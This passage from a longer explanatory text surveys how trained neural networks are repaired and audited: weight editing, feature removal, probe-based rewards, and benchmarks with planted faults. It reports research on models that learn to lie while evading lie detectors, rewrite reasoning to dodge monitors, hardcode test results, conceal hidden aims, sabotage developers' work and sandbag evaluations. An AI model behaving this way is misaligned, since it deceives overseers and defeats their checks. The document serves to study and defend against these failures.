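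Examining a model's activations is more useful when searching the training data for words from the failure doesn't find the examples responsible. Searching for "vodka" would not have found the untranslated responses, and searching for "50 words" would have returned many ordinary requests for short answers. Activations can group examples that share little vocabulary but push the model in the same direction. They may also reveal a failure that nobody has noticed and so nobody would have known to search for.

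Access to the training data also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with a planted fault. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, where the documents responsible were, found the cause easily, and descriptions of the model's activations didn't improve their results. Agents that could also search data from later stages did worse, apparently because they mostly searched the later data, and the descriptions did help them. Agents without any training data could still succeed if they had the descriptions. Outsiders usually have no access to the training data, since most companies that publish a model's weights don't release it. Even if outsiders trace a fault to that data, they can't correct the data and can only change the weights.

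## Repairing a trained model and checking the repair

The marks program had one obvious repair. Engineers who have traced a fault in a trained network can choose between at least six kinds.

### Six kinds of repair

Correcting the data or the reward and retraining removes a fault at its source, but it takes more computation than any other repair. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining as the most straightforward way to remove memorised personal details, but infeasible for current language models because of the cost. Fine-tuning needs far less computation. An instruction needs almost none and takes effect at once, so OpenAI could use one against Codex's goblins when it was too late to change the training.

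The other three repairs act on the network's internals. Steering and removing a feature happen while the model runs, so an operator can turn them off. Editing weights changes the model file, so the repaired model needs nothing extra when it runs.

| Repair | Cost and speed | Precision | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data or reward, retrain | Highest cost, slowest | Removes the source if the diagnosis is right | Other behaviour may shift, since training sets every weight again |
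| Fine-tune | Moderate to low; sometimes a few hundred examples | Often affects more than the examples cover | May hide a behaviour without removing it |
| Add an instruction | Almost free, immediate | Depends on the model following it | The fault remains and may reappear |
| Steer activations | Cheap once someone has found a direction | Uneven from one input to the next | Incoherent answers at high strength |
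| Remove a feature | Cheap once someone has trained an SAE | Good if the feature has a single role | Loses the feature's legitimate uses |
| Edit weights | Cheap for each edit | Can target a single fact | Damage can build up over many edits |

Prompting a model takes little effort, so an internal repair should have to outperform it. Steering with SAE features often fails to do so. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites one study in which steering worked less well than prompting, and another in which dictionaries of random features did as well as trained ones at editing behaviour. Lee and colleagues add that the same steering can work on one input and fail on another. In one case they describe, a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified using chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

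### The place of the fault and the place of the repair

Programmers normally repair the line where they found the fault, but they can compensate for it elsewhere. In the marks program, they could leave "- 1" alone and divide by `count + 1`, which would also give correct averages. This would be a bad repair, because `count` would still be wrong for anyone who used it later.

Networks allow even more freedom in how to repair a fault. In the faulty XOR network, the output layer uses −1 where it should use −2. An engineer could leave that weight alone and lower the first unit's weight from 1 to 0.7. The outputs would then be 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, which are all correct if anything above 0.5 counts as a 1. This change of 0.3 is smaller than the 0.6 needed to get the same final output of 0.4 by altering the faulty weight.

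A well-known method for editing language models assumes that it matters which weights are edited. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, and then edited the weights there. They searched using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring selected activations to their values from the first run.

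Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations after layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues traced much of this effect to the feed-forward modules in the middle layers, which process each token separately.

Their editing method, rank-one model editing or ROME, treats a matrix W in one of these modules as a memory. The matrix turns a key *k*, which represents the subject, into a value W*k*, which carries what the model recalls about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a suitable new value *v* and changes W so that the key returns it:

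```
W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ
Λ     = (v - W k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)
```

C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by *k* gives W*k* + (*v* − W*k*), which is *v*. The edit also affects other keys to the extent that they resemble *k*. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula, and *k* is (0.6, 0.8). The key (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to *k* and keeps its old value, while the key (1, 0) receives 60% of the change. The edit might therefore also shift the value for a subject with a similar key partway towards Paris.

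Meng and colleagues get *k* by averaging the module's activations for the subject's name after each of 50 short random openings. They get *v* by searching for the value that makes "Paris" most likely while barely changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, only slightly better than the 99.6% from fine-tuning a single layer. On harder edits, ROME's changes carried over to paraphrases without affecting other subjects, while rival methods achieved only one of these.

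In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and tried editing them at nine different layers. Edits were generally no more successful at the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

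Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when they used other editing methods, paraphrased the prompts, or tried to erase a fact. It never accounted for more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that because information builds up from layer to layer, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but not necessarily where to change it. They tested only short factual statements in English, on two fairly small models.

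Later work suggests that where a model is edited matters more for removing a fact than for changing an answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited what three models with 7 to 9 billion weights had learned about which sport various athletes play. Editing components chosen by their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, often worked no better than updating the whole model. Editing the layers that look up an athlete's sport worked better. The researchers identified these as the layers where probes became much better at reading the sport.

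Guo and colleagues checked whether the old facts were still in the weights by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the look-up layers. The edits guided by causal tracing resemble dividing by `count + 1`, which corrects the result but leaves the wrong value in memory.

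Nobody knows exactly which weights hold an athlete's sport, so Boglioni and colleagues trained models in which they knew which weights held each fact. The models had 1 billion and 7 billion weights and were trained on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. For most of the weights, training on a group's details could change only a random 5% assigned to that group. The researchers then tried three leading methods for removing such details. The best one scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, on a scale where 1 means a method targeted the right weights perfectly and 0.5 means it targeted weights indiscriminately.

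When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the true locations, it removed the addresses slightly better than the best of the three and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Fewer addresses came back after further training. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, the best existing method was just as good at preventing their return. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store memories in such a confined set of weights.

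Editing gets harder as corrections accumulate. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied edits one after another and tested the models under realistic conditions. Success rates averaged 9.3% across all methods except a form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead changes the training examples, introducing new facts through stories and questions that require reasoning. Over five batches of updates, the models forgot only a little of the earlier batches.

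### Removing a shortcut without new photographs

Fine-tuning the ranger's snow detector on more winter photographs would only teach it to detect snow again. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) designed a repair for this situation called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but used only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights.

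They used SAEs to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers, looked at the texts on which each was active, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted words associated with women. They then set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Profession correct | Profession correct, worst group | Answer matches gender |
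|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The repair nearly matched training on balanced data without using any balanced labels. People still had to complete the specification by deciding which features should matter. They couldn't do this with single neurons, because almost none were interpretable. The bottom row of the table is also a reason to look for better data first. If the ranger can get summer photographs, training on them may fix the problem without an SAE.

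*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to help judge the features and again improved biased classifiers, including one built on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Another option is to design a network with named variables from the start. Lee and colleagues describe a model of knee arthritis that works from concepts chosen by medical experts. The experts' corrections significantly improved its predictions, but the concepts don't easily transfer to other tasks.

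### Repairing misalignment with good examples

A little more training can repair some faults that seem deep. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it broadly misaligned. After 35 steps, using about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. Neither repair used the "misaligned persona" feature.

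However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the fault from spreading to other behaviour. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The researchers don't claim that light fine-tuning would repair other forms of misalignment.

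### What a clean test result shows

The regression test for the marks program needs to run only once after each change. A chatbot's answers vary, so engineers need to run many trials to test a repaired chatbot and use statistics to interpret the results.

Suppose a repaired model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

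```
(1 - p)^1000 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003
```

So the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering this upper bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

A clean result is even weaker evidence of a repair if the failure was already rare. A model that failed once in 1,000 uses on average would pass 1,000 trials 37% of the time without any repair. Prompts that used to fail often make a more informative test. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed `randomNum(10, 2)` in 26 of 30 attempts, so 30 correct answers after a repair would be clear evidence of a change, with an upper bound of just under 10% on the failure rate for that prompt. They would not be evidence about other functions with misleading parameter names.

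The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand near-copies of one prompt may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

Engineers also have to test abilities that the repair wasn't supposed to affect. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after 1,000 successive edits with published settings, MMLU scores fell to between 21% and 28% in three of five combinations of model and editing method. MMLU is a general exam with four options per question, so these scores are no better than guessing. The success rate on the edited facts remained 100%, and a check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual, so neither test revealed the damage.

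Internal readings can sometimes reveal a problem that output tests miss. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good fine-tuning data, the misaligned persona feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. A developer might use the same reading to detect an incomplete repair, but Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied the fault.

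### Proving that a repair works

A proof can cover every input in a domain, as required by the proposal to make debuggability the goal of interpretability. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the program Reluplex and used it to check 45 experimental networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden units and only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft.

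Reluplex proved, for example, that most of these networks never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. For another property, it found a counterexample, an input on which a network violated the property. Some checks ran out of time.

Like the XOR network, these networks turn negative sums into 0. Once you know which units are at 0, the rest is linear arithmetic that a program can check for infinitely many inputs at once. But 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations of zero and nonzero units, so the program has to rule out large groups of combinations together.

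Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove much narrower properties, such as that no tiny change to a particular picture alters its label. The ranger would want a proof that the network recognises wolves, but that would require writing "contains a wolf" as a condition on pixels, which nobody can do.

Researchers can also calculate a repair that is proven to meet its requirements. In 2021, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur changed the weights of one layer while keeping the same units at 0. The outputs then depend linearly on those weights, so a standard optimisation method can find the smallest change that satisfies every requirement, or show that no change to that layer will. Lowering a weight to 0.7 in the XOR network is a repair of this kind, and its four possible inputs can be checked by hand. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier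 on a list of misclassified pictures, and an aircraft network on flat slices of its input space. The guarantee covers only those inputs, and the repaired network can do worse on others.

Interpretability can shorten proofs about a model's accuracy. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. One way to prove such a minimum is to run the model on every possible input. Understanding how the transformers worked allowed much shorter proofs, although these tended to guarantee a lower accuracy.

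### Using a model's internals as a reward

Proofs aren't available for problems such as hallucination, where a model presents false claims as facts. Fine-tuning a model to hallucinate less requires someone to judge whether its claims are true, which is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this judging with probes on the model's activations. They work at Goodfire, so the results come from the company that developed the method.

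In one study, researchers asked Gemma-3-12B for long factual answers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches. They used the results to train probes that flag likely hallucinations. Whenever a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes, trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded the high-scoring ones.

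The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which seems to have made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Gemma without training against the probes achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so much of the benefit didn't depend on that training.

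Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't simply become more evasive. Most standard benchmark scores stayed about the same, but the MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, although Goodfire advertises "no degradation in standard benchmarks". The final evaluation used largely the same Gemini procedure that had supplied the probes' training labels, so it could share the labels' mistakes, although Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand.

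### Training against an instrument

Rewarding a model for a good probe reading could teach it to produce the reading without the good behaviour. Programmers can make a similar mistake by silencing a warning without fixing its cause. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by computing the rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't raise its score by rearranging its activations. They saw no sign that it had learned to fool the probes, which worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. They say more training might change this.

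A frozen detector isn't always enough. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of honest and deceptive answers. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a detected lie. This imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it.

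In some settings, models that learned by trying out their own answers ended up lying more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. The detector never read the activations of the model being trained, so the model must have learned to write lies that the detector missed. Models trained the same way became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept them close to the original model. Models that learned only from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

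This experiment was harsher than Goodfire's because it rewarded successful lies more than the truth. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) therefore studied coding tasks in which models naturally learn to cheat by writing the expected test results directly into their programs. When they trained models against a deception detector, some stayed honest, but others became deceptive and evaded it.

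Cundy and Gleave also cite earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and the model changed its written reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor. In another, using a flattery probe to help choose between candidate answers reduced flattery. The risk that a model learns to evade the detector depends on the detector's accuracy, how freely the model can explore, and whether cheating earns more reward. A developer who trains against a detector can't rely on its readings alone to tell whether the fault is gone, and needs a test that played no part in the training.

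## Testing whether the tools find faults that were planted

A debugger is worth having if people find more faults with it than without it, or find them sooner. Success stories rarely include that comparison. Descriptions of activations helped Anthropic find the untranslated examples that caused Opus 4.6's Russian replies, but no second team searched for the cause without the descriptions, so nobody knows how much they helped.

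Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works on interpretability and called the state of the field "largely unproductive". They wanted researchers to use benchmarks to test their tools on diagnosis and debugging. They also explained that studying a network's internals should let people search for flaws without knowing in advance what they are, whereas a test set reveals only the flaws that its examples trigger.

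### Faults with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary trained network, so when a tool finds few or none, we can't tell whether the network has few faults or the tool missed them. Software engineers have a similar problem with their tests. One solution is mutation testing, in which they deliberately break a program in a small way and check whether any test fails. For example, changing `>= 7` to `> 7` in the marks program would make it fail a student whose average is exactly 7. The regression test with the marks 4 and 6 would still pass, because an average of 5 is a fail under either rule, so the programmer learns that the tests need another case.

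Researchers can plant a fault in a network through its training data. Suppose they train ten wolf classifiers, five of which rely on snow in the background, and ask engineers to use a tool to identify those five. If the engineers flag all ten, they catch every fault, but they could have done that without the tool. So the experiment has to count false alarms as well as faults found, and compare both with the results of engineers working without the tool.

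### Heat maps of birds and dogs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted faults in a network's training data, its weights, and the inputs it received after training. The paper then tested 15 methods of drawing heat maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the output.

One of the planted data faults was a set of training images in which every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps revealed this, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 for visual similarity to a target map based on the background alone, where 1 means identical.

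The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, which lowered test accuracy from 94% to 88%. They then compared this network's maps of the mislabelled pictures with those from a network trained with the right labels. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of which labels were wrong. With some methods, the maps also barely changed when the researchers randomised a network's later layers, as in Adebayo's earlier check of saliency maps. When a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothing, its maps could look much like those of a network trained on clothing.

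The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. These are the median ratings for three kinds of heat map:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
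|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the one that relied on backgrounds. Most said that the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some recommended the classifier anyway. A heat map should matter most for this fault, because a classifier that relies on backgrounds can still make predictions that look fine.

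Everyone in the study saw heat maps, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done with predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves. A person without medical training couldn't check predictions about X-rays that way.

### A shortcut nobody mentioned

The researchers who tested those heat maps knew that the background was the problem, but an engineer usually doesn't know what the problem is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

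They planted three shortcuts in classifiers of X-rays and dog breeds: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one dataset, for instance, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they computed a score:

```
score = P(network outputs class j after the shortcut is added,
          given that it did not output j before)
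```

Here *j* is the class that the shortcut indicates. For example, the score is 0.9 if adding the tag to 100 X-rays that the network had assigned to older age groups changes 90 of its answers to "before puberty". The researchers counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

The researchers tested heat maps, Been Kim's method for testing concepts, and influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on an output. Heat maps and the concept method could detect a visible shortcut, such as the tag or the stripes, when the researchers already knew about it. Both were less effective at detecting the blur. When the researchers looked only at explanations of pictures without the shortcut, as an unsuspecting engineer would, no method could conclusively distinguish a faulty network from a sound one. Heat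 maps also produced false alarms, suggesting that sound networks relied on a shortcut they did not use.

This time the user study had a control condition, in which participants saw only predictions. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the unwarned group detect a faulty model. Only the concept method helped the warned group, and only when the shortcut was visible.

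The score itself comes from testing the network's outputs. Someone who suspects the tag can paste it onto some X-rays and see whether the answers change, without any explanation of the network's internals. The tools were therefore most reliable when an engineer already suspected the tag and had the least need of their help to check it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this experiment with a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some types may detect unknown shortcuts after all. But even if explanations of faulty and sound networks differ measurably, a person may not see the difference.

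Stephen Casper, who wrote the parable of Alice and Bob, worked with colleagues on a way around the missing examples. Their benchmark, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), tests tools on image classifiers with implanted triggers, details that make a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever they appear in a picture. Heat maps often failed to point to the trigger even in pictures that contained it. The benchmark also tests tools that generate new pictures from the network itself, in which people then try to recognise the trigger. As Räuker and colleagues note, such tools don't depend on a particular dataset, so an engineer could in principle discover a trigger that appears in none of the available photographs.

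### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In 2025 Anthropic published the results of an "auditing game", in which one group of researchers planted a fault in a language model and others tried to find it. The fault was an aim that would explain dozens of the model's odd habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, describe its training. It was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as for recipes with chocolate and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal its reason for doing so.

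According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and failed despite extensive efforts.

The three successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, and the comparison can't separate their effects, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it is often taken to be. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did become active when the model was considering its aim, but a search of the training data could also find the text that taught the model about reward models. Another effective technique, which didn't use activations, was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model sometimes revealed its aim this way, because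 it had been trained to conceal the aim only in its role as the assistant.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore repeated it with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer.

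The agents did well with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the first SAE was essentially a complicated way to search for the incriminating text. To test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English, they trained both the NLA and an SAE only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the model's habits. Its report had to establish that the model knew those habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

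Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

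This is the clearest case so far of an interpretability tool helping agents find a planted fault that they almost never found without it. But the agents with the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, and they didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. Knowing the fault also helped the researchers choose which layer to train the NLA on. They picked one just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the reason for them. An engineer investigating an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several expensive NLAs.

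### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test than one model with one hidden aim. It uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model quietly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess using either a milder or a stronger method, which makes four models per behaviour. The milder method showed the model examples of not confessing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

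The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per model with each set of tools, so the success rate for each set comes from 896 investigations:

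| Added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated behaviour-testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

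The three best tools were black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. Their advantage came from a helper model, which wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the responses. When agents had to write their own text-completion prompts, they didn't use the text-completion tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

The effect of the interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They tested an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and two forms of steering. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training, agents with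 these tools did worse than agents with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on the document models and 3.8 on the conversation models. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the models with milder training, which may have inflated the results for that group.

Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent find planted behaviours that it usually missed by chatting. On one of the models with a planted scepticism towards laws regulating AI, the agent found it in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features about regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

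An agent can get the right evidence from a tool and still not reach the right conclusion. Another planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The SAE showed features about competitive programming, but the agents asked only generic coding questions and never tried an impossible problem. Other tools misled the agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating those reports.

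So giving an agent a debugger didn't generally make it better at debugging. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest that it may narrow as agents become more capable. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025. A stronger one might have known how to use a feature about competitive programming. It might also have written its own varied prompts, which would reduce the helper's advantage.

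### When a person reads the evidence

An experienced person may notice faults that an automated agent misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models.

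The researcher identified all five correctly. The agent's report and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also produced incriminating transcripts of the other two, including explicit statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

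The saboteurs in that audit didn't try to hide the faults, so the auditors could find them from behaviour without examining the internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, one team prepared five models to mislead a team of human investigators. Some of the models performed below their real ability on certain tests, and the rest were harmless but had distracting habits. Using conversations, test results and probes on activations, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three harmless ones, so most of the models they flagged didn't need repair. The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the distracting habits triggered them too. When the investigators were later allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still slightly below the average of 2.5 expected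 from tossing a coin.

### What practitioners do with explanations

People who build models for a living can also misread these tools. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two interpretability tools on a dataset with planted problems, then surveyed 197 others. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The models in that study were much simpler than the networks behind chatbots, so unfamiliar technology does not fully explain these mistakes.

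Other practitioners hardly use such tools. In 2023 Agathe Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 developers of computer vision models and gave them a scenario in which they had to look for failures. Their methods varied widely, and they overlooked some kinds of failure. They generally didn't use the relevant tools that researchers had developed, though they may not have missed much, given how poorly heat maps performed in the planted-fault experiments.

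An explanation can also make people feel that they understand a model without helping them predict it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which heat maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its answers to new pictures. Their later paper cites a 2021 study in which heat maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training pictures did. Showing similar pictures is a useful baseline because it takes little work and requires no theory of how the network works inside.

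### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All of this evidence is limited because researchers chose the faults. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not represent those in real models. They may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely. Karvonen and colleagues' results support this concern, because the kinds of tool that had helped with planted faults didn't help with naturally occurring behaviour.

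The way a fault is planted can also favour a particular tool. In AuditBench, raw text completion reached success rates above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. This is unsurprising, since a model continuing a document may well produce something like the documents it was trained on. A fault that arises naturally may not leave such traces.

One reply is to vary how the faults are planted, as AuditBench does. On its hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones such as OpenAI's goblins, which weren't hidden, because the people who plant faults often train the model to hide them. If the planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a tool's failure is stronger evidence than its success.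 The heat maps couldn't expose a planted hospital tag, so there is little reason to trust them to find an unknown defect in a real hospital's network.

For most of the planted faults tested so far, an engineer has little reason to train an SAE or an NLA, because black-box methods find as many. But the best black-box tools in AuditBench require more access than an ordinary customer has, because they bypass the usual chat format or write part of the model's reply for it. They also work by getting the model to reveal the fault in its output. In the game with the hidden aim, agents that relied on conversation almost never worked out why the model behaved as it did, whereas the NLA's output sometimes revealed the reason.

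It is harder to say how much an expert would gain. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes failed in ways that people wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that doesn't help an agent might still help a researcher. The saboteur experiment shows that a person and an agent can perform very differently, but both were reading the same transcripts. To measure how much interpretability helps experts, researchers would need many teams with the same training data and the same ability to query the model, and would let only half of them look inside it. Anthropic's 2025 game had four teams, and the one that couldn't look inside the model couldn't see the data either.
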